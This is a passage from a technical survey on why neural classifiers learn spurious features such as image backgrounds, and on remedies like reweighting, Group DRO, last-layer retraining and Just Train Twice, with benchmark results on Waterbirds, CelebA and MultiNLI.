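With $a=0.95$, as in Waterbirds, the factor is 0.9, so the spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. With $a=0.6$, the factor is 0.2, and the spurious feature must be more than five times as strong. With balanced groups, the condition cannot hold. When it does hold, the expected loss early in training is below $\ln 2$, the loss of a 50:50 guess, on every majority example and above it on every minority example. In a real network trained on Waterbirds, the response to backgrounds alone settled much faster than the response to birds alone.

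The proof assumes a network so wide that its weights barely change during training, which makes it behave like a linear model on fixed features (the neural tangent kernel regime). It also assumes inputs in which the core and spurious signals are cleanly separate directions. Fazla and Hashemi define "strength" only as an unknown non-negative quantity, so nobody can measure it in a photograph and check in advance whether the condition holds.

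The exact threshold also depends on the model. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed a small non-linear network and got the same condition with both strengths cubed, where strength is the length of a feature's vector. To meet this condition, the spurious feature has to be only 1.04 times as strong as the core feature at $a=0.95$ and 1.71 times as strong at $a=0.6$. In both analyses balance protects the core feature, but neither gives a threshold that can be relied on.

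A network may not keep relying on the feature it learns first. Deng and colleagues show that their network has learned almost nothing about the core feature by the end of the early phase, when its worst-group accuracy is zero. Training normally continues long after that, and the condition does not establish whether the network later learns the core feature as thoroughly as the spurious one.

### Larger models and minority examples

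A large network can also fit the training data by memorising the examples that the spurious feature gets wrong. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of different sizes with a loss that gave every group equal total weight. Larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst group. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training example exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the figures were 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for the best of the large ones. This pattern depends on the equal weighting, since models trained with plain ERM did badly on the worst group at every size.

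Sagawa and colleagues explain the effect by counting the examples a model has to memorise. In their simulation, 2,700 of 3,000 examples belong to the majority, and the core feature is noisy. A rule based on the core feature alone would misclassify about 480 examples (16%), while a rule based on the spurious feature misclassifies only the 300 minority examples. Memorising an example requires larger weights, and training favours small ones, so a large model uses the spurious feature and memorises the 300. A small model cannot memorise them, and because the groups are weighted equally, misclassifying them would add heavily to the loss, so it uses the core feature.

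When the groups were equal in size, a model using the spurious rule would have had to memorise 1,500 examples, and large models did better on the worst group than any small one. Replacing the spurious feature with noise also removed the harm from increasing model size. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this harm for linear models, but only when the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data.

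Weighting the examples did not help the large models because it does not change the max-margin classifier. Once a model can fit every example, the example weights affect the path training takes but not the direction the model's parameters converge to.

### Cross-entropy and large margins

Training can favour memorisation even when the core feature has no noise and the model has fewer weights than training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using a linear model with 300 features and 1,000 training examples. The core feature equals the label, which is $\pm1$. The spurious feature is $\pm10$, and its sign matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The other 298 features are random noise. The model classified every training example correctly but fewer than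 40% of the test examples.

They blame cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss, because it leads training towards the max-margin classifier. For a margin of 1, the core feature alone needs a weight of 1. The spurious feature is ten times as large, so a weight of only 0.1 gives the majority the same margin. Each minority example then has a margin of $-1$. Raising it by 2 with that example's noise features adds about $2^2/298=0.013$ to the sum of squared weights and has little effect on other examples. With five minority examples, the sum of squared weights is roughly 0.08, compared with 1 for the core feature alone.

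Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature when that feature is large enough and the minority is small relative to the number of features. Their experiment has about 100 minority examples, for which the same rough arithmetic gives 1.35, more than the figure for the core feature. Slow convergence, as in statistical skew, therefore probably also contributed to the failure in that experiment.

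Their remedy is a loss that stops rewarding margins beyond some point. In a model with one core and one spurious feature, both $\pm1$, the margin is $w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{spurious}}$ for the majority and $w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{spurious}}$ for the minority. The two are equal only if the spurious weight is zero. One of their four losses adds a penalty on large scores:

$$\ln(1+e^{-z})+\lambda z^2.$$

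With $\lambda=0.1$, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 and rises on either side. The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. Puli and colleagues chose the settings either by worst-group accuracy on validation data or by average accuracy over the classes. Only the first method requires group labels.

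| Data set | Cross-entropy, group labels | Four new losses, group labels | Cross-entropy, no group labels | Four new losses, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 69.1 | 74.5–78.7 |
| CelebA | 72.8 | 79.4–82.8 | 57.5 | 70.3–76.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 67.8–69.9 | 60.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

All four losses beat cross-entropy in every column, though each figure is an average of only two runs. The gains show that the choice of loss matters, but not why. Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed the penalty above based on a different theory, in which features learned early leave too little gradient for the others. Puli and colleagues reply that this theory's assumptions fail in their linear example, where the penalty still works.

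### Learning rates

Cross-entropy's results on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied learning rates more systematically. Most of its experiments used a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and continued training until the model classified every training example correctly.

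Higher learning rates made models more robust on artificial data, on modified digits and photographs, and on CelebA and Waterbirds. The benefit held for several architectures, up to the point where training became unstable. Barsbey and colleagues also varied batch size, momentum, weight penalties and two specialised training methods, one of which was focal loss, which emphasises difficult examples. A high learning rate matched or beat these alternatives on a combination of robustness, use of core features and compressibility.

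They propose that confident mistakes explain the benefit. Networks learn the spurious feature first at any learning rate, but a high rate makes their scores grow quickly. Suppose a model follows the spurious feature and 5% of examples conflict with it. If every score has size 1, the conflicting examples account for 18% of the total loss. At size 5 they account for 98%, because the loss on the other examples is almost zero. The next updates come mostly from the conflicting examples and are large enough to break the network's reliance on the spurious feature. Across data sets, test accuracy was strongly correlated with the conflicting examples' peak share of the loss during training.

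Puli and colleagues offer nearly the opposite explanation. In their best CelebA run, which combined a high learning rate with strong weight decay, the loss stayed near 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. They conclude that unstable training kept the margins small and similar. Barsbey and colleagues' explanation requires scores to become large, at least for a while. Both could be right, since Puli and colleagues' run used weight decay and stopped early, while Barsbey and colleagues' runs mostly did neither. No experiment has yet tested the two explanations against each other, and Barsbey and colleagues describe their own as far from complete.

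### Testing the accounts

Every account predicts that more minority examples would help, although in Coloured MNIST there must be enough to bring colour's agreement with the label below 75%. Their predictions differ for other changes. Some entries in this table follow from the formulas, and others are inferred from the proposed mechanism.

| Account | More data with the same mix of groups | A loss that limits margins | A higher learning rate |
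|---|---|---|---|
| The spurious feature predicts better (Coloured MNIST) | No help | No help | No help |
| Geometric skew | Helps if it adds hard minority examples | May help | No effect on the final direction |
| Statistical skew | No help | Helps | Helps slightly, like longer training |
| Learning speed | No help | No clear prediction | Does not change which feature comes first |
| Memorisation by large models | Helps once the model can no longer memorise, if groups have equal weight | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
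| Preference for large margins | Helps once memorising the minority costs too much | Helps | Helps only if it keeps margins similar |

The duplication experiment supports the statistical skew explanation, because extra copies increased reliance on the spurious feature without changing the geometry. Plain ERM did poorly at every model size, so it can fail without memorisation. A small model can misclassify the minority examples, as the heavily penalised Waterbirds network did. New losses and higher learning rates improved results without any new data, so part of the problem on Waterbirds and CelebA lies in how the model is fitted. These gains are also evidence against any account in which the order of learning alone decides the outcome.

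The main experiments in these papers don't test the effect of enlarging the sample while keeping the mix of groups and the model fixed, so it is unclear whether collecting more of the same data would help. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains all failures, even in the simplest tasks.

If a model uses a spurious feature, the easiest experiment is to try several learning rates and levels of weight decay and compare worst-group accuracy. If the core feature determines the label, a loss that limits margins is worth trying next, and training with it takes no longer than with cross-entropy. If the core feature is only partly reliable, as in Coloured MNIST, a model that better optimises the same average loss will still rely on colour, so the user has to change the mix of examples or the objective.

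## Rebalancing the data when group labels are available

A group label records which group an example belongs to, such as "waterbird on land". With these labels, a trainer can change how much each group counts, so that relying on the spurious feature no longer lowers the training loss. This can help even on Coloured MNIST. If all four combinations of class and colour count equally, colour predicts the label only half the time, while shape still predicts it 75% of the time.

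### Waterbirds by group

Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of each kind of bird in the Waterbirds training set on its usual background. In the validation and test sets they placed only 50% on it, so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure accuracy reliably.

| Group | Training images | Weight per image | Images kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 56 |
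| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 56 |
| Total | 4,795 | | 224 |

The group names in the table follow Sagawa and colleagues, who describe the 56 images as waterbirds on land. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) use the same data and give the same four counts, but swap the names, so the largest group appears as waterbirds on water.

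### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting keeps every example but makes the groups count equally:

1. Count the examples $n_g$ in each of the $m$ groups.
2. Give each example in group $g$ the weight $w_g=n/(m\,n_g)$, where $n$ is the total number of examples.
3. Minimise the weighted average loss. Alternatively, draw the training batches so that each group supplies the same number of examples on average.
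4. Choose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

For waterbirds on land, the weight is $4{,}795/(4\times56)=21.4$. With the sampling version, a batch of 128 contains about 32 images from each group. Over 4,795 draws, each image of a waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while only about 29% of the images of landbirds on land appear at all.

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, then trains with plain ERM. On Waterbirds this leaves $4\times56=224$ images, less than 5% of the data. On CelebA, whose smallest group contains 1,387 blond men, it leaves 5,548 of 162,770 portraits. Training is therefore much faster. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, the median epoch took 5 minutes with subsampling and 33 minutes with reweighting.

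### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Some groups are harder than others, so equal weights don't guarantee similar losses. Group DRO instead minimises the largest of the groups' average training losses $L_g$:

$$\min_f\max_g L_g(f).$$

An earlier algorithm trained on the single worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Their version gives each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

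1. Estimate the current loss $L_g$ of each group.
2. Raise the weights of groups with high losses, using a step size $\eta$:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

3. Update the network to reduce $\sum_g q_gL_g$.

Suppose the four weights start at 25%, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the losses are 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.6 for landbirds on water, 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. After one update, the weight on waterbirds on land rises to 27%. If the losses stayed the same for twenty updates, it would reach 77%, and the weight on landbirds on land would fall to 4%. In practice, the network improves on waterbirds on land as their weight grows, and that weight falls again once another group has a higher loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses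 the same update in an extension that also guards against shifts within each group.

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some set of fixed group weights would give the same model as Group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as running Group DRO. For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. Suppose there are two groups and three possible models. The first model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two groups, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. Group DRO selects the third model because its worst-group loss is lowest. Minimising a weighted average of the group losses never selects that model, because one of the first two always has a weighted average of 0.5 or less.

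Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In a Group DRO network with a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the user tunes. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and 0.03 for the largest (landbirds on land). Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

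### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the features that the earlier layers compute into a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues change only this layer, in a method they call deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network on all the training data with plain ERM. This step needs no group labels.
2. Run held-out images with group labels through the network and record their features.
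3. Select equally many images from each group. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so this gives 532.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a logistic regression to the recorded features, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random selections, and average the resulting weights.

The penalty strength is the only new setting to tune. Once the features are stored, fitting takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training images for this step gave clearly worse results. A likely reason is that the network has already fitted those images, so their features make the rare groups look easier than they are.

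### Why weights lose their effect

When a network classifies every training image correctly and with near certainty, every loss is close to zero, so multiplying a loss by 21 makes little difference. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) observed this across several architectures and data sets, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but for most ratios the networks eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

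The exponential loss shows why. If an example has margin $z$ and weight $W$, its loss is

$$W e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\ln W)},$$

so the weight acts like a reduction of the margin by $\ln W$. Within each class of Waterbirds, an image with the unusual background has 19 times the weight of one with the usual background, and $\ln 19$ is 2.9. That is a large change for a margin of 5 and a negligible one for a margin of 100.

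In the invented bird example from the section on geometric skew, the max-margin classifier gave the background 0.75 times the weight of the core feature. It misclassified a new waterbird on land, which happens whenever this ratio exceeds 0.5. The table shows the ratio that minimises the exponential loss on the same birds when the length of the model's weight vector is limited.

| Maximum length of the weight vector | Ratio with equal example weights | Ratio when birds on land count 19 times |
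|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With reweighting, the model classifies the new bird correctly up to a weight vector length of about 8.8, compared with 2.2 without reweighting. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length to the training loss, keeps the weights in the range where reweighting works. Early stopping ends training before the weights grow beyond that range.

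For deep networks, Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored part of the effect but that dropout, another common regulariser, did not. The influence of the example weights then depends on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with the deployment distribution. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the fading theoretically in terms of margins. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises the later findings as showing that weights can still help when training stops after finitely many steps, depending on how they change the margin and how well they balance the training and target distributions.

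Group DRO has the same weakness, since the worst group's training loss is also near zero when the network fits all the training data. Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one epoch, which raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 86.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 88.3% on CelebA.

Subsampling avoids the problem by changing which examples determine the margin. When a trainer keeps 56 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, the hardest one has only a 5% chance of remaining. If the hardest remaining waterbird on water has a core value of 2, the same as the hardest waterbird on land in the invented example, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight, however long training lasts. Groups of equal size are also about equally likely to contain very hard birds, which removes most of the geometric skew. The statistical skew disappears because the background now matches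 the label in exactly half of the images.

Idrissi and colleagues tested this on four data sets by allowing only weak regularisation and no early stopping. Average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for reweighting, 10.3 for Group DRO, 9.4 for plain ERM and 1.5 for subsampling. Reweighting's lead over ERM therefore shrank from 4.9 points to 2.3, while subsampling's lead grew from 5.3 to 13.2.

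### Results on three data sets

Two older comparisons tuned their methods in similar ways, and both chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Sagawa and colleagues searched the same grid of penalties for ERM, reweighting and Group DRO, with a limited extra search over $C$ for Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and ran each combination five times, but they report only worst-group accuracy.

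Neither comparison included last-layer retraining, so its scores come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who took at least some competing scores from earlier papers. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the most recent scores in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, but they copied most of the older methods' scores from a 2023 benchmark. Their method, SCER, adds a term to the worst-group loss that penalises a last layer for responding to differences between backgrounds within a class and rewards it for responding to differences between classes on the same background.

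Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then, where available, average accuracy, in per cent.

| Source | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | ERM | 63.7 / 97.0 | 47.8 / 94.9 | 66.4 / 82.8 |
| | Reweighting | 88.0 / 95.1 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 64.8 / 81.2 |
| | Group DRO | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| Idrissi and colleagues, 2021 | ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
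| | Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
| | Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| | Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | ERM | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 | 65.9 / 82.8 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| Park and colleagues, 2025 | ERM | 69.1 / 84.1 | 62.6 / 95.1 | 66.8 / 80.9 |
| | Resampling | 77.7 / 89.4 | 87.4 / 92.0 | 72.3 / 77.2 |
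| | Group DRO | 78.6 / 88.8 | 89.0 / 91.4 | 76.0 / 81.1 |
| | SCER | 91.2 / 92.1 | 91.4 / 92.7 | 76.8 / 80.4 |

The averages for Waterbirds are not all comparable. Sagawa and Kirichenko weight the groups by their shares in the training set, where unusual backgrounds are rare. Park's average for ERM is much lower, which suggests that Park took a plain average over the test set, where half the backgrounds are unusual.

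Reported worst-group accuracy for ERM on Waterbirds ranges from 63.7% to 85.5%. Idrissi and colleagues also tuned the batch size and searched learning rates and weight decay independently, which probably explains much of the difference. Subsampling improved on their well-tuned ERM by only 3.6 points on Waterbirds and 5.9 on CelebA, so much of the larger gain in other papers may come from poorly tuned baselines. However, this ERM did use group labels, because its settings were chosen for the best worst-group validation accuracy.

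On MultiNLI, reweighting and subsampling barely improved on ERM, or did worse. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so the spurious feature can't help with most of the data and the network has to learn other features. Balancing all six groups by subsampling removes a mild correlation but discards most of the data, keeping 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that Group DRO did better because it can adjust how strongly it penalises the correlation. This is a conjecture, but Group DRO's advantage over fixed balancing, about 8 points or more, appears in both of the older comparisons.

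Newer methods have not clearly improved on the best results on these data sets. SCER scores 91.2% on Waterbirds, about the same as Group DRO's 91.4% six years earlier. It is slightly below Group DRO on MultiNLI, at 76.8%, and 2.5 points above it on CelebA. The section on checking remedies covers whether these benchmarks are still a good test.

SCER's advantage is clearer when a group is extremely rare or absent. On a version of Coloured MNIST with an 80% correlation between colour and label, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 73.1%, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone, while ERM had 30.9%. With a 99% correlation, Group DRO fell to 38.7% and SCER to 56.0%. When Park and colleagues removed one group from the training set, leaving no examples of it to reweight, resampling reached 16.3%, Group DRO 44.1% and SCER 59.6%.

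### Whether ERM already learns the core features

The success of last-layer retraining suggests that ERM learns useful core features but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
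|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network trained without any images of birds on unusual backgrounds could still recognise birds almost as well as one trained on data with no correlation between bird and background. All these networks were pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so some of the core features may come from that pretraining.

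A second experiment used small networks and images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed the object to classify. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. A logistic regression fitted to their features on balanced data could still classify the object with high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck, which are much harder to tell apart. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the regression came close to the best possible accuracy for all three kinds of object.

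*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compares ERM and Group DRO networks after retraining the last layer of each. If ERM's features were much worse, a large gap would remain. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after retraining, in per cent.

| How the network learned its features | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
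| Plain ERM | 68.9 → 91.1 | 44.0 → 89.4 | 67.5 → 72.6 |
| Group DRO with early stopping | 90.7 → 89.9 | 90.6 → 91.1 | 73.5 → 73.3 |

Retraining reduced the gap between the two methods from 21.8 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds, and from 46.6 to 1.7 on CelebA. This is strong evidence that most of ERM's failure on these two image sets lies in the last layer. The evidence is weaker for MultiNLI, where retraining helped less and the best Group DRO scores in the earlier comparisons were 78%.

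One objection to last-layer retraining is that the last layer receives only what the earlier layers pass on. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They trained a classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A user who suspects this problem can inspect individual features, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) does with maps of the image regions that activate each neuron.

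Kirichenko and colleagues also report a case where retraining the last layer achieved much less than training the whole network. An ordinary ImageNet network classified images by shape 21% of the time when they combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Retraining its last layer on images without their natural texture raised this to 34%, whereas training a whole network on those images gave 81%. But the fully trained network was less accurate on normal ImageNet photographs, at 60.3% compared with 65.1% for last-layer retraining.

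On Waterbirds, the advantage of last-layer retraining over methods that learn only from the training set may also come partly from the extra examples in the validation set. That set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Last-layer retraining learns from them, while most competing methods use them only to choose settings. SSA, which also trains on the validation data, reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA and 76.6% on MultiNLI.

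### The cost of group labels

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) warn in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* that group labels can be prohibitively expensive and may miss subtler biases that a model has learned. The cost depends mainly on how many examples need labels. At an assumed ten seconds each, labelling gender in all 162,770 CelebA training portraits would take about 450 hours.

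Last-layer retraining needs far fewer labels. The CelebA validation set contains 182 blond men, so a selection balanced across the four groups has 728 portraits, 0.4% of the size of the training set. Finding them takes more than 728 labels, because someone has to check all 3,056 blond people to find the 182 men. Adding about 400 portraits of people who are not blond brings the total to about 3,450 labels, which take just under 10 hours. The search is easier than usual in Waterbirds, because half the waterbirds in its validation set are on land. If only 5% were, as in the training set, someone would have to check about 2,660 waterbirds to find 133 on land.

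Group labels can help even if they describe the spurious feature imperfectly. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender on CelebA with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as glasses. This gave group DRO 64 groups instead of four. Its worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

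A small budget for group labels is best spent on validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the mean worst-group accuracy over four data sets fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 17.2 for reweighting, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. Plain ERM with group labels only for validation reached 73.5%, while subsampling with group labels only for training reached 68.4%. Small validation groups give imprecise estimates. With 133 images in a group, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of about 12 points at 95% confidence, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two settings is weak evidence that one is better. Someone who can't afford group labels for the training set can still use a small group-labelled validation set to tune methods that infer groups from a model's mistakes.

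## Reducing spurious correlation without group labels

Often nobody has recorded the spurious feature, or even knows what it is. Most methods for this case exploit the network's reliance on that feature. A network that relies on the background misclassifies mainly birds on unusual backgrounds, so its errors can substitute for the missing group labels. These errors are most useful early in training, because networks often learn the spurious feature first.

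### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Evan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses these errors directly:

1. Train a network with plain ERM and stop early.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network from scratch on all the data. Give each listed example a weight of $\lambda$ and every other example a weight of 1.

Stopping early matters because a standard network eventually classifies every Waterbirds training image correctly, which would leave the list empty.

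Here are ten invented photographs. The first network follows the background, and in photograph 4 reeds hide most of the water.

| Photograph | Label | Background | First network's prediction | Weight with $\lambda=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Waterbird | Water | Waterbird | 1 each |
| 4 | Waterbird | Water | Landbird | 7 |
| 5 | Waterbird | Land | Landbird | 7 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | Landbird | Land | Landbird | 1 each |
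| 10 | Landbird | Water | Waterbird | 7 |

The background matches the label in eight of the ten photographs. In the second run, the weights of those eight add up to 14, and the weights of the other two also add up to 14. A rule that follows the background is therefore right on only half the total weight, while a rule that follows the bird is right on all of it. With $\lambda=4$, the background would still match the label on 58% of the weight. With $\lambda=20$, it would match on only 40%, and the network could lower its loss by learning that water indicates a landbird.

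Photograph 4 got extra weight although it belongs to a common group. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how much such cases dilute the list. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples whose spurious feature matches the label, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the first network's prediction departs from the spurious feature. Among the errors, the share of examples from the rare groups is

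$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For Waterbirds, with $\rho=0.95$ and an assumed $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, the share is 72%. The list would contain about 235 of the 240 images with unusual backgrounds and 91 of the 4,555 others, and a weight $\lambda$ of about 31 would give the two groups equal total weight. At $\varepsilon=0.10$ the share falls to 32%, and images whose background matches their label carry more than two thirds of the total weight, however large $\lambda$ is.

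### Discovering groups

Clustering can find groups without relying on errors. GEORGE trains a network with plain ERM and clusters its internal features within each class. It then treats the clusters as groups and trains a second network with an objective like that of Group DRO. This works if images with the same background have similar features. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of Waterbirds images where this holds, even though the birds look quite different. But the clusters need not follow the spurious feature. Portraits differ in many ways besides gender, which may be why GEORGE reaches only 53.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. ExMap, a later method, clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction.

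Garg and colleagues build the groups into the classifier, which they call a neural classification tree. After a first round of training, they split each class into an easy branch, which contains the training examples the network classified correctly, and a hard branch with the rest. They then train the network again with a separate output for each branch, so Waterbirds has four outputs. A third round can split the branches further. For a new image, the highest output gives both the class and the branch, so the user learns whether the image resembles the easy or the hard cases.

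On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch captured 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the easy branch captured 92.3% of landbirds on land. The hard branch can still contain more landbirds on land than on water, because landbirds on land are much more common. If the same rates held for the training images and the remaining 7.7% of landbirds on land all went to the hard branch, it would contain about 151 landbirds on water and 269 on land.

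Garg and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for separate outputs. In one setting of their model, any single classifier misclassifies at least 15.9% of either the easy or the hard cases, while two specialised classifiers would each misclassify 1.3%. The comparison assumes that every image reaches the right classifier. That assumption partly reveals the label, because anyone who can see the background and knows whether it matches the label can work out the label.

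The next table gives worst-group and then average accuracy, in per cent, from their comparison. They copied the other methods' Waterbirds and CelebA scores from earlier papers. UMNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which 8 is rare, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. EIIL searches for the division of the data that most violates the requirement that one classifier be best on every part.

| Method | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA | UMNIST |
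|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 63.3 / 97.3 | 40.3 / 95.7 | 93.9 / 98.7 |
| JTT | Yes | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 92.2 / 98.5 |
| EIIL | Yes | 87.3 / 93.1 | 81.3 / 89.5 | 94.0 / 97.6 |
| GEORGE | No | 76.2 / 95.7 | 53.7 / 94.6 | 95.7 / 98.1 |
| ExMap | No | 92.5 / 96.0 | 84.4 / 91.8 | 96.7 / 97.6 |
| Classification tree | No | 88.0 / 92.8 | 86.1 / 88.4 | 93.7 / 97.5 |

Plain ERM did about as well as the tree and better than JTT on both UMNIST and ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear mainly beside benign lesions. On the ISIC images without patches, the AUC was 0.922 for ERM, 0.924 for the tree and 0.862 for JTT. A model's errors identify groups poorly when the rare examples are not much harder to learn than the common ones, and Garg and colleagues state that their method requires this difference in difficulty.

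### Selecting a training subset

A trainer can remove the examples that most lead the model to learn the spurious feature, instead of adding weight to the rare groups. Fazla and Hashemi describe experiments from *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) in which removing a small fraction of the examples with the spurious feature, particularly those whose core feature is hard to learn, significantly raised worst-group accuracy. A blurred waterbird on a clear lake is one such example, because it is easiest to classify correctly by the water. Similarly, in the invented example of geometric skew, the max-margin classifier ignored the background once the hardest birds on usual backgrounds were removed.

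Those experiments used group labels to find the examples. Ordinary difficulty scores are a poor substitute, because an unusual background raises an example's loss whether or not the bird itself is hard to recognise. Fazla and Hashemi therefore compute two scores for each example:

1. Train a first network for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, give each example the weight $e^{-\text{loss}/\text{median loss}}$, which favours examples that the network already fits and so strengthens its reliance on the spurious feature.
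2. Average each example's loss over these epochs. This is its spurious score.
3. Freeze the first network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's scores before computing the loss.
4. Average the loss of the second network alone over its epochs. This is the core score.
5. Cluster the examples by their losses in the first network, and select the high-loss cluster, which should contain the rare groups.
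6. Fill the remaining places from the low-loss cluster. For a subset of 40% or more, take the examples with the lowest core scores, which leaves out the hard birds on usual backgrounds. For a smaller subset, draw evenly from 50 levels of core score to keep some variety.
7. Train an ordinary network on the subset, with equal total weight for each class.

Step 3 pushes the second network towards the core feature. If the first network gives the correct class a probability of 95% for a waterbird on water, the combined loss is only 0.05 before the second network has learned anything. If the first network gives the correct class a probability of 5% for a waterbird on land, the combined loss is 3.0. To reduce it, the second network has to use a feature other than the background.

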